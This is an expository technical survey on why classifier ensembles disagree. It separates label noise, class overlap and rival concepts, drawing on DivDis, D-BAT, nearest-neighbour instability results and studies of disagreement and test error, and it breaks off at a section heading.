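# Label noise, class overlap and rival concepts as causes of ensemble disagreement

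## What should ensemble disagreement reveal, and what else can cause it?

An ensemble is a group of classifiers trained on the same task with the same labelled data. Its members may be separate models or several output layers (heads) on one shared network. Engineers have averaged members' predictions for decades because the average tends to be more accurate than a single member. They also use the spread of the predictions as a rough gauge of how far to trust the average. In the early 2020s, some researchers began using the spread to find ambiguity in the labelled data. When members that fit the data equally well give different answers on new inputs, these researchers infer that the data are compatible with more than one concept, and that a person should say which concept the labels stand for.

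Classifiers also disagree for more ordinary reasons. Someone may have entered the wrong label, the photograph may be too poor for anyone to classify, or the labellers may have disagreed with each other. Anyone who acts on disagreement needs to know which of these has happened. Most of the relevant evidence comes from research on other problems, namely training on bad labels, estimating uncertainty and choosing which examples to label next.

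### A cow in the desert and three other pictures

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, imagine a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Every cow in the labelled data stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that sorts by animal and one that sorts by background both get all of these pictures right, but they disagree on a cow in the desert, which the first labels "cow" and the second "camel".

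In this example, the labelled training pictures are the source data, and the unlabelled, differently distributed pictures used to compare the members are the target data. The animal is the intended concept, which the annotators wanted the labels to track. The background is a cue, a feature that went along with the intended concept in the source data. Concept ambiguity occurs when two or more concepts fit the source labels about equally well but classify some target inputs differently. Lee and colleagues cite a real case, a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in the chest to treat it. A classifier trained on those images can learn to detect drains, and it then does worse on patients who have not yet been treated.

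We now add three more pictures. One is so blurred that the brown shape in it could be either animal. This is class overlap, in which the input's features do not determine its class, so perfect labelling would not help.

Another example is a sharp photograph in the source data of a cow on grass, which an annotator accidentally recorded as a camel. This is a mislabel, a recorded label that is wrong by the standard the annotators were trying to apply. One member of the ensemble may memorise it, which means fitting that individual label although the general pattern predicts the opposite, and may then label similar cows as camels. Another member may ignore it.

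The last of the four pictures shows an alpaca, which annotators must label either "camel" or "cow". Some choose "camel" because alpacas belong to the camel family, and others choose "cow" because they see no hump. Annotator disagreement means that different people give the same input different labels, whether because of error, an unclear input or different concepts. The alpaca is the awkward case of the four because the annotators may indeed have different concepts in mind.

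### Label probability and the lowest achievable error

In a two-class task, the label probability η(x) is the probability that input x receives label 1, here "camel". Even a person who knew η(x) exactly for every picture would make mistakes where it lies strictly between 0 and 1. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in their influential survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, call the best possible rule the "pointwise Bayes predictor". If all mistakes are equally bad, this rule answers "camel" when η(x) is above one half and "cow" when it is below. It errs on input x with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)), and the average of this probability over all inputs is the lowest error that a classifier of any size can achieve. For example, if two pictures in a hundred are blurred, with η(x) = 0.4, and the rest are clear and correctly labelled, the lowest achievable error is 0.02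 × 0.4, or 0.8 per cent.

Random mislabels also affect η(x). If annotators accidentally flip five labels in a hundred, a clear picture of a cow has a 0.05 probability of being labelled "camel". A slightly ambiguous picture of a cow, labelled carefully, can have the same η(x), so the recorded labels alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Doing so requires a standard from outside the data, such as a careful second look.

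### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty remains even with full knowledge of the label probabilities, while epistemic uncertainty is the part that more knowledge would remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the Swahili word *kichwa*. A person who speaks no Swahili might give even odds on whether the word means "head" or "tail", just as they would for the coin. A dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word but not about the coin. The uncertainty is aleatoric for the blurred photograph, as it is for the coin, and epistemic for the cow in the desert.

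The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the setting. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the learner has one feature but separate cleanly when it has a second, so uncertainty that looked irreducible goes away. A sharper camera would likewise remove the uncertainty about the blurred photograph. The line also depends on the choice of model. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, gives the example of a linear model that is too simple for its task. The error that remains after infinite data is irreducible for that model, so one school counts it as aleatoric. Another school counts it as epistemic because one should pick a better model.

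| Input | Probability of the label "camel" | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Cow in the desert | Near 0 under the intended concept, near 1 if the labels track background | One correct label for a cow on sand |
| Blurred photograph | Somewhere around one half | Only a better picture |
| Cow recorded as a camel | Near 0 with careful labelling; the recorded label is "camel" all the same | A second look at the label |
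| Alpaca | The share of annotators who press "camel" | A ruling on what "camel" covers, if that is why they differ |

Ensemble disagreement is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), a study of ensembles that predict what happens next in a simulated world, gives the usual interpretation that disagreement should be large where the model lacks knowledge and should shrink as the model gains it. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a way to calibrate both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, illustrates the difference with two cases. If every member spreads its probability evenly over the classes, the ensemble is uncertain but its members agree, and the uncertainty is aleatoric. If each member is confident in a different class, the uncertainty is epistemic.

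On that account, every member of an ensemble should give the blurred photograph the same middling probability. Real members are trained on finite data, so one may output 0.45 and another 0.58, which counts as a disagreement when their verdicts are compared. Blur can also increase disagreement by moving an image away from the training data. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026), which combined several programs for outlining a structure in brain scans, points out that a change in image quality is such a shift. If the shift is larger for some members than for others, they will disagree more. The paper concludes that its ensemble measures cannot easily be assigned to either kind of uncertainty. The study used brain scans and did not involve rival concepts, but its caution applies to any ensemble given worse images than those it was trained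 on.

A second pair of terms sorts disagreement by its cause. Noise-driven disagreement comes from mislabels, class overlap or chance in labelling. Hypothesis-driven disagreement comes from members having learned different concepts. These categories do not always correspond to aleatoric and epistemic disagreement, respectively. When noisy labels lead two members to different estimates of the same η(x), the gap reflects a lack of knowledge that more labels would remedy, so it is epistemic even though noise produced it.

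### Concept ambiguity is one part of epistemic uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty therefore has to be divided further. The most familiar part comes from a shortage of data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain it through the version space, the set of all hypotheses that make no mistakes on the data so far. New examples can remove hypotheses from this set but never add any. With enough examples, a sound learner ends up with the best hypothesis available to it.

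More pictures of cows on grass, however, will never rule out the background classifier. Several hypotheses can be optimal on the training distribution and still give different predictions away from it, and *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (2023) lists this as a separate source of epistemic uncertainty.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the point as a theorem using a very small example. An input is either 0 or 1, and every training example has input 0. Labels at input 0 are random and independent of a hidden coin flip J, while the label at input 1 equals J. A learner has to predict the label at input 1. The training examples contain no information about J, so the learner's uncertainty stays at exactly one bit however many there are. All of this uncertainty is epistemic, because a person who knew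 J would have none, and a single label at input 1 would remove it.

Young uses this to divide uncertainty into three kinds: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce. Concept ambiguity fits the third kind well. In the cow example, J is whether the labels follow the animal or the background, and input 1 is the cow in the desert. Applying the proof to cows is an inference, since Young's paper is about defining epistemic uncertainty and doesn't discuss rival concepts. But the proof requires only that the source data look the same whatever the value of J, and a perfect match between animal and background guarantees this.

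The difficulty can persist even when the match is imperfect. Young also considers source data in which a small share s of the examples comes from the informative region. Uncertainty then falls as data accumulate, but n examples produce almost no reduction until s reaches roughly 1/n. If desert cows make up one picture in ten thousand, a source set of a thousand pictures barely reduces the uncertainty.

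An ordinary ensemble will not necessarily show the ambiguity. Young proves two results, each for an idealised way of training. In the first, members learn from many simulated versions of a task and training has one best answer, so they all converge on the same hedged prediction and their disagreement vanishes. In a noisy version of the example above, the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats (a fair coin toss is 0.693), but the disagreement of eight-member ensembles fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. The second result concerns linear models with more parameters than examples, where the spread of predictions depends on how widely the engineer scattered the random starting weights, which is unrelated to what the data leave open. Young expects practical ensembles to fall somewhere between these two cases.

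Lee and colleagues make a similar complaint from experience. Neural networks tend to learn the simplest feature that predicts the labels. Separate training runs share this tendency, so all the members of an ordinary ensemble may learn to classify images by their background. They will then confidently agree that the cow in the desert is a camel. This is why researchers build ensembles that are trained to disagree.

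### How a detector works: DivDis and D-BAT

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis (short for "diversify and disambiguate"), starts from the near-optimal set, also called the Rashomon set. This set contains every model whose loss on the source distribution is at most some small tolerance ε, where the loss measures how badly the model's predictions fit the labels. The animal classifier and the background classifier both belong to it. Because both fit the labels perfectly in the cow and camel example, that example doesn't address how large ε must be when the labels contain noise. The full set is far too large to search, so DivDis treats two models as the same if they give the same predictions on the target data, which is one particular collection of unlabelled pictures. This leaves a much smaller set of different ways to label those pictures.

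To find members of that collection, DivDis trains one network with several heads, usually two. Each head learns to predict the source labels in the ordinary way, by minimising cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. At the same time the training penalises dependence between the heads' predictions on the target data. The measure of dependence is mutual information. For heads 1 and 2, with a and b running over the possible labels, it is

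I = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p₁(a) · p₂(b)) ],

where p(a, b) is how often head 1 predicts a while head 2 predicts b on the same input, and p₁ and p₂ are how often each head predicts each label overall. The quantity is zero when the prediction of one head gives no clue to the prediction of the other.

The penalty uses mutual information instead of the rate of agreement because a head could disagree with another head by copying it and reversing every answer on the target data, while still relying on the same feature. A perfect copy and a perfect reversal both have the maximum mutual information, so the penalty discourages both. Suppose the target set has equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. A head that classifies by animal and a head that classifies by background agree on half of these pictures. When the background head predicts "camel", the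 animal head is still equally likely to predict "cow" or "camel", so the mutual information is zero and the penalty favours pairs like this.

An optional third term keeps the share of "cow" and "camel" predictions on the target data near a chosen value, which prevents a head from giving the same answer for every input. The full objective is the sum of the source losses and the two weighted penalties. In a two-dimensional toy task, Lee and colleagues observed that both heads first settled on nearly the same boundary, then moved apart to boundaries that relied on different features while still fitting the source data.

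(The name "mutual information" turns up again in uncertainty estimation with a different meaning. The mutual information score is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions, where entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads over the classes. It applies to one input at a time and is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. The DivDis penalty compares two heads across many inputs.)

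The second stage chooses between the heads. DivDis ranks every target input x by the total distance between head predictions, Σ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)| over all pairs of heads, and a person labels the inputs at the top of the list. DivDis then selects the head that labels the most of these inputs correctly. Lee and colleagues use sixteen labels by default, though a single label was enough in one image task. They also try two other ways to choose a head. Labelling a random sample of the target data needs more labels, while inspecting which region of a source image each head responds to needs none.

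*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) introduced D-BAT, which was developed at the same time as DivDis. D-BAT trains a first model normally, then trains a second to fit the source labels while minimising an agreement term on each unlabelled target input. This term is lowest when the second model contradicts the first on every target input, whereas DivDis only encourages the models' predictions to be independent across the whole target set.

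The method ranks images by how far apart the heads' predictions are, regardless of the cause. A desert cow on which two confident heads differ rightly goes to the top of the list. If the heads also happen to differ on blurred photographs, those rise too, but their labels are of little use. Over sixteen such pictures, each head would be right about half the time, so the choice between animal and background would be close to a coin toss. With alpacas, the choice would depend on which annotator was on duty. A user who confuses these causes could therefore collect labels that don't help identify the right head. This follows from the scoring rule and is not something Lee and colleagues report.

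### Why concept extrapolation needs such a detector

Some of the interest in these methods comes from AI safety. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) observe in *Concept Extrapolation* that most human concepts are bundles of features that usually occur together. For a long time, a stopped heart, lasting unresponsiveness and a decaying brain occurred together reliably enough for a stopped heart to define death. Then surgeons learned to stop and restart a heart. Franklin and colleagues call this separation of features "model splintering", and they call the attempt to extend the old concept safely to the new circumstances "concept extrapolation". A system cannot begin to do this unless something detects that its training no longer determines what the concept means.

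Stuart Armstrong, one of the authors, described the next step in episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022). When features that used to be correlated no longer are, the system should generate several candidate interpretations of its training. Armstrong adds that the unlabelled data determine which candidates are worth having. A picture of one digit above another contains hundreds of usable features, even details as small as the left curve of a zero, and only the new pictures show which of them are no longer correlated.

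In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. Their proprietary algorithm produced two hypotheses about the reward, "get the coin" and "go right", and a person chose between them with one bit of feedback. When coins were placed at random, the resulting agent collected the coin in 71.7 per cent of levels, compared with 59.1 per cent for a standard agent and 55.5 per cent for a simple policy of moving right. Benjamin Plaut, of the University of California, Berkeley, has a research agenda for AI safety that also starts with detecting distribution shift or uncertainty, and then has the agent act cautiously, for instance by asking for help.

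Both errors matter for this purpose. An overseer will soon ignore a system that stops to ask about every blurred photograph. If the system instead dismisses the desert cow as noise, it will keep treating sand as a sign of a camel.

### What the original tests covered

The main experiments for DivDis use what Lee and colleagues call complete correlation, meaning that the cue always predicts the label in the source data. In the Waterbirds benchmark, pictures of water birds and land birds are pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Lee and colleagues removed every source image in which bird and background did not match, but kept all four combinations in the unlabelled target data. Accuracy on the worst-classified combination was 82.4 per cent for DivDis and 34.8 per cent for an ordinary two-member ensemble. This is strong evidence that the method finds a rival concept when one exists and fits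 the source labels perfectly. Lee and colleagues added no label noise in these tests, which makes the disagreement easier to interpret.

In a toy experiment, Lee and colleagues added noise along one axis of their two-dimensional task, so that even the correct boundary made some errors on the source data. The two heads still recovered both the correct boundary and its rival, so a concept can remain a candidate even when it fits the labels less well than the alternative. But the task was built to contain two concepts. Testing whether noise alone can be mistaken for ambiguity would require a noisy task with only one concept. Lee and colleagues say that the heads will not become diverse where only one function can achieve low training loss. That is close to true by definition when labels are clean, but when they are noisy, many functions that differ only in how they treat the noise can reach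 much the same loss.

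## Why do mislabelled examples and class overlap make independently trained models disagree?

Noise is easiest to study in an ordinary ensemble, whose members train separately with no reward for disagreeing. Mislabels and class overlap make these members disagree in two ways. Each member estimates where η(x) crosses one half from a limited number of labels, so different members put the crossing in slightly different places. This sampling error shrinks as the data grow. Members can also memorise individual labels and extend them to similar inputs, which may keep causing disagreement however large the source data become.

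### Sampling error near the boundary

The k-nearest-neighbour classifier makes sampling error easy to see. It finds the k labelled examples most similar to a new input and predicts their majority label. Suppose that pictures like x are labelled "camel" with probability 0.6. Predicting "camel" then gives the lowest error, but a vote among 25 neighbours produces "cow" about 15 per cent of the time by chance. Two ensemble members with separate training samples therefore disagree on x with probability 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about 26 per cent. With 101 neighbours, they disagree about 4 per cent of the time. If the probability of the label "camel" is 0.9, even 25 neighbours almost never produce the wrong majority.

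The disagreement is therefore concentrated where η(x) is close to one half. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in its guarantees for this classifier. The largest part of the classifier's chance of departing from the best possible rule is the chance that an input falls near the boundary.

Sun, Qiao and Cheng (2014), in *Stabilized Nearest Neighbor Classifier and Its Statistical Properties*, worked out how fast this disagreement disappears. They define "classification instability" as the probability that two classifiers, trained on independent samples of the same size, give different labels to a random input. For k nearest neighbours it shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. They also treat the wider family of classifiers that estimate η(x) and then check whether the estimate exceeds one half. Here the rate depends on how many inputs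 are borderline, which they express as

P(0 < |η(X) − ½| ≤ ε) ≤ C · ε^α.

A large α means that few inputs have η close to one half. Under some further conditions, instability falls with the sample size n at the rate n^(−αγ/(2γ+d)), where d is the number of features and γ measures how smoothly η varies. Instability therefore falls faster when there are fewer borderline inputs and more slowly when there are more features.

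Models can still disagree after their accuracy has stopped improving. In one simulation by Sun and colleagues, two classes overlap so heavily that the lowest achievable error is 21.5 per cent. A weighted nearest-neighbour classifier trained on 500 examples had an error of 21.52 per cent, yet two such classifiers disagreed on 7.9 per cent of inputs. By Sun and colleagues' formula for this task, disagreement would be about 1.6 per cent with 50,000 examples, so a hundred times as much data reduces it a little less than fivefold.

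### Copying a single label

Now let k be 1, so that each member simply repeats the label of the most similar example it has seen. This is memorisation in its purest form. Suppose that both members have enough data for the nearest example to have nearly the same label probability as x itself, and write η for η(x). The first member answers 1 with probability η, because that is how often its one neighbour received the label 1. The second member has an independent sample and a different neighbour, so it also answers 1 with probability η, independently of the first. They disagree if the first copies a 1 and the second a 0, or the other way round:

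P(disagreement at x) = η(1 − η) + (1 − η)η = 2η(1 − η).

At η = 0.7 this is 0.42. Two classifiers that had learned the majority label would both answer 1 there and would never disagree.

The same formula covers mislabels. If annotators accidentally flip 10 per cent of the labels in each class, every clear picture has η equal to 0.1 or 0.9, and two memorising members disagree on it with probability 0.18. If they flip 20 per cent, the probability is 0.32. The formula does not depend on sample size, because a larger sample brings the neighbour closer to x but the neighbour's label is still a single draw.

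| Label probability η(x) | One nearest neighbour | Majority of 25 neighbours | True majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (clear picture, 10% flips) | 0.18 | under 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.8 (clear picture, 20% flips) | 0.32 | under 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0 |

*Probability that two members trained on independent samples disagree, if all the neighbours share the label probability of x.*

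Sun and colleagues' simulated task shows how much the two mechanisms can differ. Averaged over all inputs, 2η(1 − η) lies between the lowest achievable error, e, and 2e(1 − e). In this task e is 21.5 per cent, so single-neighbour classifiers would keep disagreeing on between 21.5 and 34 per cent of inputs however much data they had.

It is hard to tell the cause of disagreement from a pairwise rate like this. If half the members of an ensemble classified by animal and half by background, two members picked at random would disagree on the cow in the desert half the time. Two single-neighbour members would also disagree half the time on a blurred photograph with η(x) = 0.5.

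### Whether neural networks copy noise

These ensembles are not built from single-neighbour classifiers, so the formula matters only if neural networks behave similarly. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, found that they often do. They trained a large image network to tell animals from objects in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Before training, they relabelled 30 per cent of the cats in the training set as objects, which made only 3 per cent of all labels wrong. They trained the network until it fitted every training label. On new pictures, it classified roughly 30 per cent of cats as objects and classified the other animals almost normally, although the training labels did not identify which animals were cats.

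This network behaved more like a device that draws a label at random with the right probabilities than like a network that had learned the majority label, which would have called every cat an animal. When Nakkiran and Bansal varied the share of mislabelled pictures in one class from zero to one, the network's error on that class rose roughly in proportion to that share. The best possible classifier would have predicted the correct label until the share reached one half, then switched to the wrong one.

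These are averages over many cats. The disagreement formula depends on a stronger claim, that a freshly trained network calls any particular cat an object about 30 per cent of the time. Nakkiran and Bansal support this claim only with preliminary experiments. If it holds, two such networks trained on independent samples would disagree on a cat with probability 0.42. They proved the averaged claim for the single-neighbour classifier but not for neural networks.

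If training stops before a network has fitted the wrong labels, the network does not reproduce them on new pictures. Strong regularisation (a penalty that favours simpler solutions) had the same effect on another type of classifier.

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) explains the role of timing with a mathematical model. Each input has two patches. One contains a signal that matches the true label, and the other contains random noise peculiar to that example. Training labels are flipped with a probability below one half. A small two-layer network then learns in two stages. In the first, it learns mainly the signal. By the end of that stage, it classifies every correctly labelled example correctly and gives the mislabelled examples their true class. Because those predictions conflict with the recorded labels, the loss on the mislabelled examples is still high,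 and training continues to reduce it. In the second stage, the network fits some of the wrong labels by memorising those examples' noise patches.

The flipped labels also cause errors on new inputs. At the end of the second stage, the test error is at least half the smaller of the two flip probabilities, so at least 5 per cent when both are 10 per cent. This result assumes that the test inputs contain the random patches from training examples, with some fresh noise added. The patches represent misleading features that recur in the real world. What the network memorised about these patches would not affect its predictions on inputs without them.

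The theorem is about a single network, but it suggests that ensemble members stopped after the first stage should agree much more than members trained to the end, because the signal is common to all of them. Early stopping might therefore help an engineer find rival concepts by removing some noise-driven disagreement. It would leave open whether a member relies on the animal or the background, since both fit the correctly labelled examples.

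### Members that share one training set

The derivation for single-neighbour classifiers assumed independent samples. Two such classifiers with the same training set are identical, so they never disagree. Neural networks with the same training set still differ, because each run starts from random weights and processes the examples in a random order. A number called the random seed determines both.

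If all the ensemble members fit every label in a shared training set, they agree on every training input, even where the label is wrong. They all classify the mislabelled cow on grass as a camel. They can differ only in how they reach those predictions and in what they predict for other inputs.

Shwartz, Stern and Weinshall (2022), in *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks*, looked at how they got there. Their study is the basis of DisagreeNet, a filter for bad labels. In one experiment they trained ten copies of an image network called DenseNet on CIFAR-10, after changing 20 per cent of the labels to another class chosen at random. After each epoch (one pass through the training data) they computed, for every training example, the share of the N networks that predicted its recorded label y:

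TPA(x, y) = (1/N) · Σ 1[fᵢ(x) = y].

TPA stands for "true positive agreement", and 1[·] equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Averaging TPA over epochs gives the "ensemble learning pace", which is high for an example that all the networks learn early and lower for one that some learn late.

The networks learned correctly labelled examples in much the same order, so at a given epoch either nearly all of them got an example right or nearly all got it wrong. They learned mislabelled examples later, and each one at different times in different networks. Shwartz and colleagues compared the number of networks that got each example right with the binomial distribution expected if the networks learned independently. The counts were close to that distribution for mislabelled examples but far from it for correctly labelled ones.

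To follow agreement across the whole training set, Shwartz and colleagues used a "bimodal index", the sum of two square roots:

BI = √(share of examples all networks get right) + √(share all networks get wrong).

The index rose while the networks learned the clean examples, fell when they began to memorise the wrong labels, and in some runs rose again. This pattern follows from how the index is calculated. If the networks have learned all of the clean 80 per cent and none of the rest, the index is √0.8 + √0.2, or 1.34. If each network has then memorised its own random half of the wrong labels, the index falls to about 0.91, because all ten almost never agree on a mislabelled example. Once they have memorised everything, it rises to 1.

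Shwartz and colleagues also proved a theorem about a much simpler ensemble, made of linear regression models that start from random weights and learn by gradient descent. They measure disagreement by how much the models' errors vary on test inputs. If one more training step increases every model's test error (their definition of overfitting), it also increases the disagreement. The proof assumes that the models share a training set, the steps are small, there are many models, and training has gone on long enough for the starting weights to have a negligible effect.

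The argument starts from the fact that a training step raises a model's test error when it points against the step that training on the test data would produce. The change in disagreement splits into two terms. The first involves the average step over all the models and is zero because the average model already fits the training data as well as possible. The second is positive exactly when the models overfit. But this kind of linear regression has a single best fit, so the models hardly differ once their starting weights have little effect. The theorem motivates the experiments but does not explain their results, because it gives only the direction of a very small change and leaves out label noise.

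The timing effect has a more serious limit in the search for rival concepts, which is that it can only be measured on labelled examples. Shwartz and colleagues measured it on training examples, and their score compares the networks' predictions with the recorded label. An unlabelled picture of a cow in a desert has no recorded label, so the score can't be computed for it. The effect may also be weaker for real labelling mistakes. Networks trained on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing pictures in which more than 35 per cent of the labels are thought to be wrong, showed hardly any overfitting.

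In later work by the same group, Stern, Shwartz and Weinshall (2023, *United We Stand*) trained five networks on the same noisy labels with different seeds, then counted how many of the five made each wrong prediction on new test pictures. In many of their settings, most wrong predictions were each made by only one or two of the networks, while correct predictions tended to be shared. On harder tasks, such as CIFAR-100 with its hundred classes, a majority of the networks shared more of the errors. Memorised noise in a shared training set can therefore still make the members disagree on inputs that none of them has seen.

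### Why the disagreement rate can match the test error

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same pictures with different seeds and compared them on unlabelled test pictures. The share of test pictures on which the two networks disagreed was close to the share that a single network got wrong. Nakkiran and Bansal had already found this for pairs with separate training sets. It is more surprising when the training set is shared, because one might expect the networks to make the same mistakes and so rarely disagree.

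Jiang and colleagues prove that the disagreement rate between two training runs equals the error rate of a single run, on average over runs, if the runs taken together are calibrated. In a two-class task, let q be the share of runs that answer 1 on a given input. Calibration means that, among inputs with the same q, a fraction q have the label 1. Two random runs disagree on such an input with probability 2q(1 − q). A random run is wrong with probability 1 − q on the inputs labelled 1 and with probability q on the rest, so its error rate across these inputs is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is also 2q(1 − q).

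This is the formula from the single-neighbour case, with q in place of η. Single-neighbour classifiers are calibrated because the share that predict 1 equals η. At η = 0.7, two of them disagree 42 per cent of the time, and each disagrees with a freshly drawn label just as often. Classifiers that have learned the majority label are not calibrated in this sense, because they all predict 1 when only 70 per cent of the labels are 1. Their disagreement is therefore zero, while their error is 30 per cent.

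The equality implies that disagreement is not always a sign of missing knowledge. When the runs are calibrated, their average disagreement cannot fall below the lowest achievable error, so irreducible error shows up as disagreement. For example, if every picture in a two-class task is clear but annotators flip 20 per cent of the labels at random, a calibrated set of runs, judged by labels with the same noise, must disagree on at least 20 per cent of pictures, even if the source data are compatible with only one concept.

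Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, note that this disagreement rate in general measures total uncertainty, the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They attribute most of it to aleatoric uncertainty when the inputs resemble the training data. The rate compares only the members' predicted classes, so it doesn't distinguish confident predictions from near ties.

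Kirsch and Gal also question how useful the equality is. Checking calibration requires the labels that the equality was meant to make unnecessary, as Jiang and colleagues accept. In Kirsch and Gal's experiments, calibration got worse as members disagreed more, and it did not carry over reliably to shifted data. Jiang and colleagues' own results on shifted data were mixed but better than one might fear. They trained networks on one of four styles of image (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on a large general image collection, the equality held approximately for all but three of the pairings of training and test style.

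If every member has learned the background, the equality fails completely on desert cows, because disagreement is zero while every answer is wrong. A low disagreement rate therefore does not rule out a rival concept. When the rate is high, the cause may be noise alone. The equality also holds only on average. Nakkiran and Bansal found many individual pictures on which disagreement was well above or well below the error rate, so we cannot use the equality to explain why members differ on a particular input.

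### Different seeds and different data

Jiang and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures at a time to measure how much each source of variation contributes to disagreement. Pairs with the same starting weights but separate pictures disagreed on 35.4 per cent of test pictures. Pairs with the same pictures but different starting weights disagreed on 30.7 per cent, and pairs that differed only in the order of the pictures disagreed on 30.2 per cent. Test error was about 34 per cent throughout. Most of the disagreement therefore remains when every member is trained on the same labels, including the wrong ones.

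The equality between disagreement and test error that Jiang and colleagues observed is not universal. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained pairs of classifiers on bootstrap samples from nine chemistry datasets, drawing examples from each training set at random with repeats allowed. The two classifiers in a pair differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they gave different labels to between 8.0 and 21.8 per cent of the test molecules. In all nine datasets, the disagreement was roughly half to three quarters of the test error.

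Prastalo and Jablonka then replaced each classifier with an average of five. When the five shared a bootstrap sample and differed only in their seeds, the averages did not reliably agree more often than single classifiers did. When each of the five had its own bootstrap sample, disagreement between the averages fell by 40 to 54 per cent. Averaging over seeds reduces the effect of randomness in training, but all five classifiers still depend on the same random sample of examples. A large dataset did not guarantee low disagreement. The largest, with 4,658 molecules, had a disagreement rate of 15.2 per cent, close to the 16.8 per cent of the smallest, with 304. Prastalo and Jablonka did not measure label noise, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from wrong labels and how much from a shortage of data.

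Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Folds*, reviewed published studies that use ensembles to estimate uncertainty when outlining organs and tumours in medical images. Ten of these studies were described as using a "deep ensemble", which by definition has one training set and several seeds. But seven of the ten had used cross-validation, which divides the data into parts, or folds, and trains each member without one of them. Disagreement between these members combines the effects of the seed and the missing examples. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), a study of brain-tumour scans, avoids this problem by training three networks on the same data with different seeds.

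Kirscher and colleagues compared the two designs on three datasets in which several experts had outlined each image. The seed-only ensembles had better-calibrated probabilities and were slightly better at flagging failures, but on two of the datasets the fold ensembles' uncertainty matched the experts' disagreement more closely. The correlation between the ensemble's uncertainty and the variation among experts was 0.737 with folds and 0.729 with seeds for photographs of the retina, and 0.503 and 0.492 for CT scans. On the third dataset there was practically no difference. Kirscher and colleagues suggest that variation in the training data can partly mimic ambiguity in the annotations. But the gaps are small, and their measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the averaged prediction, which can be high even when all the members agree.

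Comparing members trained on shared data with members trained on bootstrap samples might still help someone looking for rival concepts. A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37 per cent of the training examples, so a mislabelled cow will influence some members but not others. A perfect match between animal and background remains in every sample. If disagreement on an input rises sharply when members are trained on resampled instead of shared data, the increase must come from their dependence on particular examples. Those examples may be mislabelled, or correct but rare, like the only photograph of a calf.

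## Why do ensembles trained to disagree seek out noisy inputs?

Members of an ordinary ensemble disagree on noisy inputs without being trained to. DivDis and D-BAT add a reward for disagreeing on the target data, while each member still has to fit the source labels. Training therefore pushes the members apart on inputs where disagreement raises the source loss least. These include photographs of cows in deserts, where the animal and the background suggest different labels, but also blurred photographs.

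### The price of a wrong answer

Suppose one head gives the best possible answer to every input and another gives the opposite answer to input x. If η(x), the probability that the label is 1, is above one half, the best answer is 1, which is wrong with probability 1 − η(x). The answer 0 is wrong with probability η(x), so switching to it adds 2η(x) − 1 to the error at x. If η(x) is below one half, the increase is 1 − 2η(x), so in both cases it equals |2η(x) − 1|. The increase is 0.98 for a clear picture with η(x) = 0.99, 0.10 for a poor one with η(x) = 0.55, and zero when η(x) = 0.5.

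The source loss is an average over source inputs, so a wrong answer also matters less if inputs like x are rare. Let p(x) be the share of the source data that x represents. A head that departs from the best answer on some set of inputs has

extra source error = Σ p(x) · |2η(x) − 1|,

with the sum running over that set. A term can be small because p(x) is close to zero, as for a cow in the desert, which the source data do not contain. It can also be small because η(x) is close to one half, as for a blurred photograph. The source loss treats the two alike.

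One percentage point of extra error therefore allows disagreement on about 1 per cent of source inputs if they all have η = 0.99, and on 10 per cent if they all have η = 0.55. This calculation is easiest to apply in the setting of *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), where each prediction can be set separately. N records then allow 2^N different models, and the near-optimal set contains all those whose accuracy is within ε of the best possible rule. With 1,000 records and ε = 0.01, a model in this set can make ten extra errors on average, so it can reverse the best rule's answer on ten clear records or on a hundred with η = 0.55. A neural network has less freedom, because reversing its prediction for one blurred picture may also reverse its predictions for similar pictures that are clear.

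Noise also complicates the definition of the near-optimal set. Lee and colleagues include every model whose source loss is at most ε. If annotators flip 5 per cent of labels at random, no model can have an expected error below 5 per cent, so a tolerance of 2 per cent leaves the set empty. A tolerance of 8 per cent lets each head exceed the minimum error by 3 points in order to disagree with the others. Measuring the tolerance from the best achievable loss is safer, as is usual in research on Rashomon sets.

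### Slight and confident disagreement

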